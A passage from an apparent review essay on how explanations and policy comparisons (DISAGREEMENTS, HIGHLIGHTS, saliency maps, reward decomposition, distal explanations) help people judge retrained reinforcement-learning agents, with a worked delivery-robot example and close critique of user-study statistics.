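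Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared the two kinds of answer more directly, though for single decisions. BDI agents choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences rather than learning from rewards. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee and that a colleague is not in her office. The answer to why it took its own card rather than a colleague's has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once full answers had more than about ten parts.

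Winikoff's 104 participants significantly preferred the shorter, contrastive answers in two scenarios and full answers in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Trust was higher with contrastive answers, at 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for a robot making pancakes and 3.67 against 3.17 for a rescue drone. But Winikoff measured understanding only by asking people to rate their own, and the ratings differed in just one of the six scenarios. Higher trust is of little use to an overseer who doesn't also understand better what the agent will do.

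A contrast can also leave out what someone wants to know. In one scenario with the pancake robot, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it instead of using a spatula. The pancake had to be ready either way, so the contrastive answer didn't mention that it was ready. Winikoff suggests that this omission is why people who had never thought of throwing the pancake preferred the full answer.

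*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gives this idea some support from outside reinforcement learning. People learned more when the foil was the choice they would probably have made themselves (average score 0.47) than when it was random (0.41). The old version of an agent is therefore a good foil only for overseers who expect the new one to behave like it.

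### How short the difference is in practice

The robot's one-line difference may be unusually short. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how fast policies change in agents that learn Q-values with neural networks. In a typical agent learning Atari games, a single learning update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states after performance had stopped improving. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

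If retraining changed the robot's action on ten squares instead of one, most of the changes on the list might be unrelated to the higher slip penalty. Software could shorten the list by leaving out changes between actions with nearly equal Q-values. Schaul and colleagues found fewer changes when they used a learning method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, which suggests that many changes are of this kind. But if the developers had raised the penalty only to 21, the best actions at the junction would also have nearly equal Q-values, and the filter could remove the one change the developers had caused on purpose.

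Another way to keep the list short is to ignore differences that affect few cases. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents a method that trains a decision tree to predict where two models disagree, and controls the tree's size by setting a minimum number of examples for each leaf. If the junction had fewer examples than that minimum, the tree would have to group it with squares where nothing had changed.

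## Which explanations help people judge whether a change was for the better?

An overseer who has found every change still has to decide whether to accept the new version. Participants in the maze study only predicted moves, so the study doesn't show which explanations help with that decision. In experiments at the Technion in Israel, people watched two agents and chose the better one. The researchers could score the agents, so they knew which choice was right.

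### Choosing the better player

Amitai and Amir compared two kinds of policy summary. A DISAGREEMENTS summary shows two agents in situations where they would act differently, while a HIGHLIGHTS summary shows one agent at its most important moments. They trained three agents to play Frogger and averaged each agent's score over ten games.

| Agent | Training games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | 110,000 |
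| Limited vision (worse at noticing incoming cars) | 2,000 | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | 50,000 |

All three agents could play reasonably well, by design. In a preliminary experiment, HIGHLIGHTS summaries had already proved useful for comparing Frogger agents with very different skills. Agents that all play decently are harder to tell apart, and comparing them is more like comparing two versions of a working agent.

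The 74 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged all three pairs. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos per pair, with each agent leading in one. Participants could replay the videos as often as they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct choice.

The DISAGREEMENTS group chose the better agent more often for every pair. An early version of Amitai and Amir's paper gives the effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations. For answers that are right or wrong, this correlation equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

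| Pair | Gap in average score | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 55,000 | 49 percentage points | 0.00002 |
| Expert and mid-range | 60,000 | 49 percentage points | 0.00002 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 5,000 | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

These effects are large. Since no group can do better than 100%, at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group can have picked the expert in either of the first two pairs. That is about what they would have achieved by guessing, even though the expert scored twice as much as its rivals.

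Participants' written reasons suggest what went wrong. In one clip, the expert's frog leapt between logs, and some people took this for indecision. One wrote that the expert "seems very indecisive" while the mid-range agent appeared to have a plan. In a summary of five clips, one odd moment can easily sway the viewer. If a clip also shows what the other agent did from the same log, the viewer can see whether leaping was the worse choice.

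The result for the last pair is less certain. A lead of 5,000 points over ten games could be partly luck, so the limited-vision agent may not have been the better player.

The experiment also changed two things at once. DISAGREEMENTS selects different moments than HIGHLIGHTS does, and it shows both agents on the same screen. Some of the advantage could come from the shared screen alone. Separating these effects would require a group that saw both agents together in situations chosen at random.

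### Identifying each agent's priorities

The Frogger agents all had the same basic aim, so the game score was a fair measure of which was better. When developers change an agent's rewards, as with the slip penalty, the overseer first has to work out what each version prioritizes. Amitai and Amir tested a similar case with three agents driving on a simulated highway. All three earned rewards for avoiding collisions, but their other rewards differed.

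- The clear-lane agent earned rewards for speed and for keeping far from the vehicle in front.
- The social-distance agent earned rewards for keeping far from the nearest few vehicles.
- The fast-right agent earned rewards for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane.

This time, 45 people saw both kinds of summary, in random order. They compared the fast-right agent with each of the other two and answered two questions per pair about which agent showed a given trait more strongly. The researchers took the correct answers from the agents' rewards.

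DISAGREEMENTS had a significant advantage only when people compared the fast-right and social-distance agents (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this advantage to an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary. The social-distance agent happened to be in the rightmost lane in all of its HIGHLIGHTS clips, so people could easily think it preferred to drive there.

In the other comparison, people did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). The clear-lane agent had no vehicles ahead of it in the clips, so it drove faster than the fast-right agent. This gave the misleading impression that it gave less priority to keeping its distance.

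Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate disadvantage. The five clips may also have left out the most informative moments, because opposite preferences cancel out in the algorithm's ranking.

The evidence for DISAGREEMENTS is strong when one agent is simply more skilled than the other, but weak when the agents have different priorities, as the two versions of the delivery robot do.

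### Accepting or rejecting an update

*Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment much closer to an overseer's job, because people judged successive versions of one agent and could reject a new one. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls on its way to a goal. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step.

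Participants learned these scores, took a short quiz and played three practice games themselves. They then completed five rounds, each with the following steps.

1. The participant watched the current agent play on a fixed board.
2. The participant went back through the run and marked a better action wherever the agent had chosen badly.
3. The software picked a new version that agreed with as many of the participant's corrections as possible.
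4. The participant saw the old and new versions play side by side, after a reminder that updates can make an agent worse.
5. The participant accepted or rejected the new version.

The researchers trained six agents in advance, each with different weights on the balls, the lava and the steps, and the software switched between them instead of retraining one agent between rounds. An update could therefore change the agent's whole style of play at once, which probably made changes easier to see than they would have been after a short round of real training.

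The experiment had four groups, with 280 people in total after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections.

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board the participant had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
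| Largest difference | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The group without a demonstration had no choice to make, since the software adopted every update automatically.

The researchers judged each choice in two ways. A choice was correct in general if the chosen version had the higher average score over the 18 boards, and correct locally if that version scored higher on the board the participant had corrected.

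People who saw the largest difference made the most correct choices overall, doing better than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). The comparison with the random-board group bears on the question that the Frogger experiment left open. That group also saw the two versions side by side, so the advantage must come from the choice of board and not from the side-by-side display.

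The results differed depending on whether the update had helped. The researchers counted an update as negative if it didn't improve the agent's score, so this category can include updates that made no difference.

| | Same board | Largest difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative updates, correct in general | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Positive updates, correct locally | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |

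The 72.7% on negative updates doesn't seem to reflect suspicion rather than understanding. Someone who rejected every update would get all the negative ones right but all the positive ones wrong, whereas the largest-difference group also did slightly better than the same-board group on positive updates when judged in general.

The same-board group did better overall at choosing the version that played better on the corrected board, though its advantage over the largest-difference group was small (p = 0.04). This is unsurprising, since the same-board group had just watched both versions play on that board.

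Participants made only one decision per update, so if an update helped on the corrected board but not in general, any choice would count as wrong by one of the two standards. In the group without a demonstration, updates improved the agent on the corrected board 74% of the time and in general 65% of the time. At least 9% of updates must therefore have helped on that board but not in general, which is about a quarter of the updates that didn't help in general.

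The 74% and 65% are the scores of someone who accepts every update, which makes them a useful baseline. They don't measure how well people judge an update without a demonstration, because nobody in that group judged one. When the largest-difference group significantly outperforms that group, it is outperforming a rule of always accepting.

The p-values also need to be read with caution. The test comparing the largest-difference and same-board groups gave U = 24,771. With one score per person, U could not exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526, so the researchers must have entered each decision separately. One person's decisions are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap of 31 percentage points would probably remain significant in a test that accounted for this, but the same-board group's small local advantage might not.

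### From single updates to trust in the agent

Better decisions in each round should produce a better final agent. The final agents of the largest-difference group averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the group without a demonstration (p < 0.0001). The group without a demonstration scored lower partly because it couldn't reject bad updates.

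Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-difference group chose the agent most often, but the gap was significant only compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02), not the other two groups (p = 0.068 and 0.078). The largest-difference group was also the only one in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves.

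The researchers take this as evidence that the demonstrations helped people trust the agent when it deserved their trust. The result is suggestive, but a significant difference in one group and no significant difference in the others doesn't establish that the groups differ. That would require testing the groups directly against each other.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which demonstration worked. Average satisfaction was 4.98 in the same-board group, 4.90 in the largest-difference group and 4.61 in the random-board group, with no significant differences. When asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, participants rated the same board highest, at 5.06, against 4.55 for the largest difference and 4.47 for a random board. They were right that the same board showed this best, but it helped them much less in rejecting bad updates.

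Similarly, in the Frogger experiment, people in the DISAGREEMENTS group chose correctly far more often than people in the HIGHLIGHTS group, but were no more confident or satisfied. In the highway experiment, most people found the two kinds of summary equally helpful. Developers who ask overseers which explanation they like best could therefore end up with one that doesn't improve the overseers' decisions.

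### A second game

A later version of *Assessing Policy Updates*, which Matan-Itamar Solomon presented at a Technion seminar in May 2026, adds a study in FruitBot, an arcade game in which a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects. The study used the same four kinds of demonstration.

The main findings held in both games. Demonstrations of the largest difference helped people tell whether an update had improved the agent in new situations, mostly when the update had made the agent worse. Same-board demonstrations helped people check whether particular corrections had worked. Both led to better final agents than demonstrations on a random board or no demonstrations.

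The abstract of the talk gives no success rates or participant numbers, so the size of the effects in FruitBot is unclear. Still, the repetition makes it less likely that the original result depended on a peculiarity of the grid. It also supports the researchers' suggestion that developers combine the two kinds of demonstration, since an overseer may want to know whether a particular fault is gone and whether the agent has become worse elsewhere.

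### Do people assume that updates help?

The same-board group judged only 42.0% of negative updates correctly and accepted the other 58%, despite the reminder that updates can do harm. *Assessing Policy Updates* attributes this to a tendency to assume that feedback improves an agent. This is plausible, since participants had just spent time correcting the agent and had a reason to expect it to get better.

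Assuming that an update helps is also a sensible starting point, and would have been right about 65% of the time in this experiment. It becomes a problem only if people keep assuming it after seeing evidence that the agent has become worse.

The 42.0% alone does not show that they did. The software chose each new version because that version matched the participant's corrections, so a version that was worse in general could still look better on the corrected board. Even an unbiased person would accept such an update after watching it succeed. In the group without a demonstration, at least a quarter of the updates that failed to help in general were like this, and possibly more.

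One result hints at a real bias. The same-board group had a clear advantage in local judgements of positive updates but no reliable advantage on negative ones, even though they had watched both versions play the board they were judging. They may have accepted evidence of improvement more readily than evidence of decline. A direct test would measure how often people accept an update after watching the new version score lower than the old one.

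The bias may also depend on who made the update. A building manager who receives a new robot from its developers has put no effort into correcting it, and may be more sceptical than these participants. But a manager who asked for fewer slips may be just as ready to believe that the new version slips less.

### When the largest difference misleads

People made the best decisions about negative updates when they saw the largest-difference board. This is expected, because the board with the largest change contributes most to the average change over the 18 boards.

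If the changes on the 18 boards are unrelated to one another and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the change on a randomly chosen board is in the same direction as the average change about 58% of the time. For the board with the largest change, the figure is a little over 70%. A real update often helps or harms on many boards at once, which would make both kinds of board more reliable, though the largest change could still be in the opposite direction from the average.

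| Change on 17 boards | Change on the other board | Average change | What the largest difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 each | −5 | +0.67 | Reject |
| −1 each | +5 | −0.67 | Accept |

In both rows, an overseer who reads the demonstration perfectly will choose the agent that does worse on average. The second row is more worrying because the demonstration makes an agent look better when it has become worse almost everywhere.

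Whether the first row is a mistake depends on the overseer's aims. If the loss of 5 stands for a robot driving into a staircase, the overseer may well want to reject the update despite the better average. The average also gives all 18 boards equal weight, though some may be more common than others in practice. An easy improvement would be to show the largest gain, the largest loss, and how many boards changed in each direction. The overseer would then see that the first update helps on 17 boards and does serious harm on one. The experiments did not test this combination.

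### Who decides what counts as better?

Developers need a scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference in score. In the gridworld study, the researchers used the same rule to choose the board, instruct the participants and mark their answers. An overseer rarely has such a rule, and one who did would hardly need the demonstration, because software could calculate each version's average score over the 18 boards and report which version was better.

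Human judgement is most useful when the reward leaves out something that matters, but using that reward to choose which situation to show people may then pick the wrong one. Suppose the new delivery robot also takes a short cut through a meeting room, which saves one step, and the reward ignores noise. The short cut gains 1 point, and the switch to the dry route gains 2. A search for the largest difference in reward would show a trip through the junction, so the building manager would approve the update without seeing the change that disturbs meetings.

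The method doesn't have to rely on scores. *Assessing Policy Updates* describes the goal as showing the two versions where their behaviour differs most, and uses the difference in scores only to measure this. Developers could instead count the squares that only one of the two routes passes through. This count would not depend on anyone's values, but it would favour long detours over short ones, whether or not they matter, so the trip through the meeting room might still not appear.

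DISAGREEMENTS also avoids an outside scoring rule, by using the agents' own estimates of how good each situation is. These estimates may be wrong, and they leave out noise for the same reason the reward does. If developers are unsure what an overseer cares about, the safest approach may be to select one demonstration for each outcome that could matter, such as delays, slips and disturbances. Yao and colleagues use a similar method, in which users name the outcomes they want to know about.

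Chance events cause a further problem that the gridworld, as described, did not have. A single side-by-side run at the junction, like a simulation of the most probable outcome, would probably not include the slip that justifies the dry route. Even after five runs, there is a 59% chance that the overseer would have seen no slip.

Choosing the run with the largest difference would instead make slips look too common. With a slip penalty of 40, the old robot scores 10 − 2 − 40 = −32 when it slips, while the new one always scores 6. The software would therefore pick a run with a slip whenever it had one, and the overseer might conclude the old robot slipped most of the time. To judge a trade-off between speed and rare accidents, the overseer needs to know how often each version slipped over many trips, as well as what a slip looks like.

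## Do explanations of single decisions help people understand the agent?

The demonstrations in those experiments showed people what two versions of an agent did, but not why. A local explanation gives the reason for one decision, and an overseer might hope to understand the policy from a handful of them. Researchers have tested this on people in several games, and the results depend heavily on what participants had to do after seeing the explanations.

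### Saliency maps on top of a policy summary

Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested local and global explanations together. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one rewarded with the usual game score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent. Half saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half saw clips chosen at random. About half of each group also saw a green saliency map on top of the video.

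Participants chose up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and lost points for wrong choices. They also compared the agents in pairs and said which one they would want to play on their behalf.

| | Average score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
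| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better at picking objects, with or without maps. Adding maps to the HIGHLIGHTS clips made almost no difference to either task. With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at picking objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.04. This is weak evidence, because nobody had predicted harm.

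The maps looked more useful when people described each agent's strategy in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The difference came mainly from people who noticed that the agents relied on the area right around Pac-Man. Maps may also have helped people choose between agents when the clips were random (p = 0.062), though guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

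The results were weak partly because most people ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of participants' written reasons mentioned them. Others misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its map lit up many areas, because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned which information was important.

Training might help people use the maps. Participants who had studied or researched AI chose the right agent in an average of 2.5 of three comparisons when their HIGHLIGHTS clips included maps, and in 1.6 when they didn't. But each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence that a trained overseer would benefit.

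Another experiment suggests that people find it hard even to connect a saliency map with the situation it describes. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched a clip of Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials, not far above guessing, and 65.5% in the second. Better maps may help. *Explain Your Move* (2019) reports that people found its more selective maps easier to interpret in chess than those of earlier methods.

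### Naming an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues used nearly the same design, with reward decomposition in place of saliency maps. They tested 127 people on agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 on Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and driving in the rightmost lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference.

This time, the local explanations helped. In both games, people who saw the reward bars were right more often than people who didn't, whether the moments were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Overall, people who saw bars for HIGHLIGHTS moments did no better than people who saw bars for random ones.

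Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination did help when an agent's preference was slight. The table shows the share of people who correctly identified two such preferences.

| | Speed over changing lanes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

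The evidence for this is thin. The confidence intervals for 55% and 44% overlap widely, and the researchers picked out these comparisons after finding no overall difference. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right a third of the time, and no group did better than that on the ghosts.

The reward bars' success may be partly due to the format, since they came with still images while the groups without bars watched videos. More importantly, the question was close to what the bars displayed, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show.

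The length of a bar depends on how likely an event is as well as on the weight of its reward. The delivery robot receives −40 for a slip and 10 for a delivery, but on the wet route the bar for slips is only −4, because slips are rare, while the bar for the delivery is 10. An overseer who ranked the rewards by bar length would conclude that the robot cares much more about deliveries than about slips. That is a fair description of what the robot expects to collect, but it doesn't show that the developers penalise slips most heavily.

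Septon and colleagues later ran two studies with a similar ranking task to test Contrastive Highlights, which shows the agent's chosen path beside the path after its second-best action. In one study, each of 90 people saw reward bars, Contrastive Highlights or both. In the other, 50 people saw all three, each with a different agent. In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either method alone.

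This is some of the best evidence that different local explanations complement each other. The bars show how much reward the agent expects from each action, and the clips show what the action leads to. But neither study had a group without explanations, so we can't tell how much Contrastive Highlights helped on its own.

### Describing how the agent decides

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people who had never taken a course in AI to explain from scratch how an agent works, which is harder than naming its priorities from a list. The agent played a simple strategy game, built for the study, in which it had to attack one quarter of the map at each decision. In a two-hour session, participants went through 14 decisions, each time predicting the agent's target and then seeing what it did.

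One group saw no explanations, and the others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, all participants described the agent's method. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on whether they included four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Both comparisons included the people who saw both explanations, so they don't establish that reward bars alone are enough to raise scores.

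The bars did reveal that the agent wrongly expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Its behaviour gave no sign of this, because it never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. The researchers traced the error to the training method, which had learned from the agent's exploratory moves. All eight participants who noticed the error had seen the bars. If about half of the participants had bars, as the design implies, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

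Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, for example by launching suicidal attacks. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps. But a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the maps may have had no effect.

Only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars found the error. Their success is still encouraging for an overseer, because a handful of local explanations led them to a general fault in the agent.

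### Predicting the next action

If understanding single decisions leads to understanding the policy, people who have seen several explanations should be able to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any of their groups got better at this over the 14 decisions, but the decisions varied a lot in difficulty, which could have hidden some improvement. Because everyone saw the same decisions, a better test would be whether the groups with explanations improved more during the session than the group without them.

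Causal explanations gave more positive results. In an earlier study, Madumal and colleagues found that people predicted an agent's actions better with causal explanations than with explanations that referred only to states and actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* then compared these causal explanations with distal ones, which also mention the later action that the current action makes possible.

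Each of the 90 participants worked through three tasks that the researchers had set up in StarCraft II, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In the tasks with explanations, participants could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked about four clips. They then saw four new clips and chose the next action. The table shows the share of correct answers.

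| | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper also gives 50% for causal explanations in the attack task, but its test statistics fit 53%.

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three tasks. The result for causal explanations is less clear. In the paper's main test, they helped significantly in the attack task (p = 0.019), but the figures show that the test treated each person's four answers as independent. The researchers also ran a t-test as a check, which gave p = 0.056. Neither test showed a significant benefit in the other two tasks.

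The advantage of distal over causal explanations was significant only in the building task, where participants chose what they themselves should do next to support the agent instead of predicting its move. Knowing which action the agent is working towards gives a person most of what they need to support it. The rise from 50% to 81% is therefore stronger evidence that distal explanations help people work with an agent than that they help people oversee one.

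In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can apply what they learn from one decision to the next. Their method trains extra models alongside the agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward affects each state. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the software compares the two routes and writes a sentence explaining, for example, that the other route passes through areas influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

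The 81 participants saw an agent in three small grids and guessed in each one whether it would go up or down to reach its goal. Some coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous, but nobody told participants which. After the first guess, the software chose the dangerous shapes so that the guess was always wrong. It kept the same shapes dangerous in the other two grids, so people could use what they had learned.

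| Explanation | People | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the sources of reward | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 21 | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values for every square | 19 | 63% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

The sentences were significantly better than no explanation, but only just (p = 0.04 in an exact test on the numbers of people). Their advantage over the other two explanations was not significant.

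The sentence also named the dangerous colour, whereas the Q-value explanation gave two averages, such as 9.84 and 9.66. Knowing which colour to avoid was enough for the remaining grids. The experiment shows that an explanation of one decision can help people predict others if the same simple reason applies to them.

The delivery robot's reasons are harder to apply to a new situation. An overseer who had heard only that the risk of slipping outweighs the extra steps at the junction would probably expect the robot to avoid the short cut with the 3% risk of slipping, but a robot trained in the altered building would use it. To predict this, the overseer would need to know that the penalty is 40 for a slip and 1 for a step, and then calculate which route has the lower expected penalty.

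### When people's ratings match their results

Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much the reward bars helped. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, people who saw the bars gave more correct answers but were no more confident or satisfied than the others. In Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, random moments with bars, and HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars all received average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, but people with bars did significantly better than people with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. In the studies of Contrastive Highlights, the combination also improved performance without significantly changing satisfaction or confidence.

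In the experiments with written explanations, by contrast, ratings were consistent with performance. In the building task, where distal explanations led to much better performance than causal ones, about 40% of the ratings for distal explanations were top marks for being complete, sufficient, satisfying and easy to understand, compared with about 20% for causal explanations. In the rescue task, neither performance nor ratings differed significantly between the two.

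Of the people who read the explanatory sentences from Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 81% found them useful, compared with 48% for the Q-values and 32% for the map of values. People also rated the sentences easier to understand than both, but their ratings of whether they knew when to trust the agent did not differ significantly.

People may be better at judging a sentence than a chart because they can tell whether they have understood a sentence. These experiments can't show whether this is true, since they used different agents and tasks. High ratings also don't mean that people have understood the right thing. An overseer would probably find the sentence about slips outweighing steps clear, and would still be wrong about the short cut.

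### Does choosing the states make the explanations global?

None of these experiments tested local explanations in isolation, because the researchers always had to choose which decisions to explain. Anderson and colleagues picked their 14 decisions partly for variety. Huber, Weitz and colleagues left out a group with only local explanations because they considered selecting the states to be a global choice already. Septon and colleagues say that Contrastive Highlights also has some properties of a global explanation. Each comparison concerns one decision, but the software ranks all the decisions in a run and shows only the most important.

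The choice of which states to show people can have a larger effect than the explanations. In the experiment with saliency maps, people who saw the maps on HIGHLIGHTS clips scored 2.55 for picking objects, compared with 0.73 for those who saw the same kind of map on random clips. Testing only one of these groups could have led to quite different conclusions about saliency maps, depending on which group was tested.

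With reward bars, however, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. This may be because the bars mostly show preferences that stay the same across situations. An agent that strongly prefers speed will show it in most highway situations, so a few random moments are enough. In Pac-Man, what an agent looks at and how it responds vary more from one moment to the next.

A set of local explanations can therefore work as a global explanation for traits that appear throughout the agent's behaviour. Unlike a complete explanation, it does not give the agent's action in every state, and it can easily leave out an exception. Bars for 20 of the delivery robot's squares would give an overseer a good idea that the robot tries to deliver parcels quickly, but they would probably not include the junction, the only square where avoiding slips changes its route.

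### Finding a change with local explanations

None of these experiments asked people to find or explain a change between two versions of an agent using only local explanations. The closest one asked people to choose between Pac-Man agents with different rewards, but everyone in it also watched the agents play. The same-board group in *Assessing Policy Updates* saw both versions in one situation, which is a comparison of behaviour rather than an explanation of a decision. Any claim that local explanations reveal a change better or worse than descriptions of policy differences therefore has to combine results from separate experiments with different agents, tasks and participants.

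Reward decomposition might do better at this than the earlier calculation about inspecting random squares suggests, because a Q-value includes expected future rewards. The table shows the bars for the delivery robot's move one square before the junction, where both versions take the same action.

| | Delivery | Steps | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 10 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| New robot | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

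The overseer would learn little from the totals alone, since a higher slip penalty could lower the total without changing the route. The parts are more informative. If the new robot still took the wet route, its bar for slips would have grown to −4. Instead, the bar has disappeared and the expected number of steps has risen by two, so the robot must be taking a longer, safer route somewhere ahead.

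Suppose the robot's path to the office passes through the junction from 30 of the 100 squares, including the junction itself. An overseer who compared both versions' bars on five random squares would have a 95% chance of missing the junction but only a 16% chance of missing all 30 squares. The overseer could follow the robot's path forward from any square where the bars had changed.

This works only if the bars show accurate predictions. With HRA, which Septon and colleagues used for their agents, the bars one square before the junction would be 10, −3 and 0 both before and after retraining, so the overseer could not tell from them that the robot had changed its route.

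## Does knowing what changed tell the overseer why?

Suppose the overseer has found the disagreement state and knows that the new robot takes the dry route at the junction. The switch could have at least four causes. The developers may have raised the penalty for slipping. The old robot may have underestimated its chance of slipping, which retraining corrected. The new robot may steer worse on wet floors. Or it may have slipped unusually often during training and now overestimate the risk.

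The right response depends on the cause. If the developers raised the penalty, the overseer only has to decide whether the new penalty is sensible, but if the robot steers worse than before, it needs more training. A list of disagreement states has the same entry in all four cases.

### Comparing the reward parts of two versions

Juozapaitis and colleagues use reward decomposition to compare one agent's actions. An overseer can also apply it to both versions of an agent in a disagreement state. At the junction, the Q-values break down as follows.

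| | Delivery | Steps | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, wet route | 10 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| New robot, wet route | 10 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Old robot, dry route | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| New robot, dry route | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |

Only the wet route's slip term changes, from −1 to −4, so the overseer can conclude that the switch has to do with slipping and not with deliveries or the length of either route. The overseer needed the policy comparison to find the junction, and the decomposition shows which reward changed the choice there.

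But the slip term is the predicted chance of slipping times the penalty, so all four causes can move it from −1 to −4.

| Cause | Slip penalty | Predicted chance of slipping | Actual chance of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher penalty | 10, then 40 | 10% for both | 10% for both |
| Corrected mistake | 40 for both | 2.5%, then 10% | 10% for both |
| Worse steering | 10 for both | 10%, then 40% | 10%, then 40% |
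| Bad luck in training | 10 for both | 10%, then 40% | 10% for both |

The developers know the penalty for slipping, so they can divide the slip term by it to get the predicted chance of a slip. To estimate the actual chance, they can send the robot down the wet route. In 50 test drives, it would slip about 5 times if the chance is 10% and about 20 times if it is 40%.

The comparison works only if both versions split their rewards in the same way and on the same scale. If the developers doubled every reward before retraining, every term would double without changing what the robot prefers. Starting at the last junction where the two versions disagree also helps. They act alike after leaving it, so a difference in the terms there can't come from a later change of route.

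Both versions must also estimate the terms accurately, which is hardest for the route a robot no longer takes. The new robot may learn about the wet route from only 20 exploratory trips. The correct slip term is −4, but with a penalty of 40, one slip in those trips would give an estimate of −2 and three would give −6.

### Separating preference from ability

Many agents learn only a total Q-value, which has no parts to compare. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a method that needs only the totals and a simulator. The method aims to keep only the disagreements that reflect different preferences.

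The method collects disagreements between agents A and B much as DISAGREEMENTS does. It keeps one if three conditions hold for the disagreement state s and the states where the agents end up:

½ × (A's confidence in s + B's confidence in s) > 0.8

|V_A(s) − V_B(s)| < 0.1

|V_A(A's end state) − V_B(B's end state)| < 0.1

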